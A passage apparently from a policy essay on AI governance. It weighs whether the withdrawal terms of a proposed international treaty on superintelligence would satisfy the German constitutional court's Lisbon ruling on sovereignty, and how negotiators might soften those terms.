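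That makes a genuine right of **withdrawal** important. In its Lisbon ruling, the court counted the freedom to leave as evidence that Germany had kept its sovereignty. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues allows withdrawal with twelve months' notice. The leaving state must cite extraordinary events that endanger its supreme interests, a condition familiar from arms control treaties, and it would judge for itself whether such events had occurred. But it must also surrender or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it would remain exposed to attack if others thought it was building superintelligence. German judges could reasonably doubt that a state is free to leave on those terms.

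The terms are meant to stop a country from using the treaty to catch up, then leaving with all its chips and racing ahead. Negotiators could ask for less, such as a year's notice during which inspections continue and the old threshold stays in force. The other parties would then learn of the danger a year ahead, but they could not be sure of stopping it.
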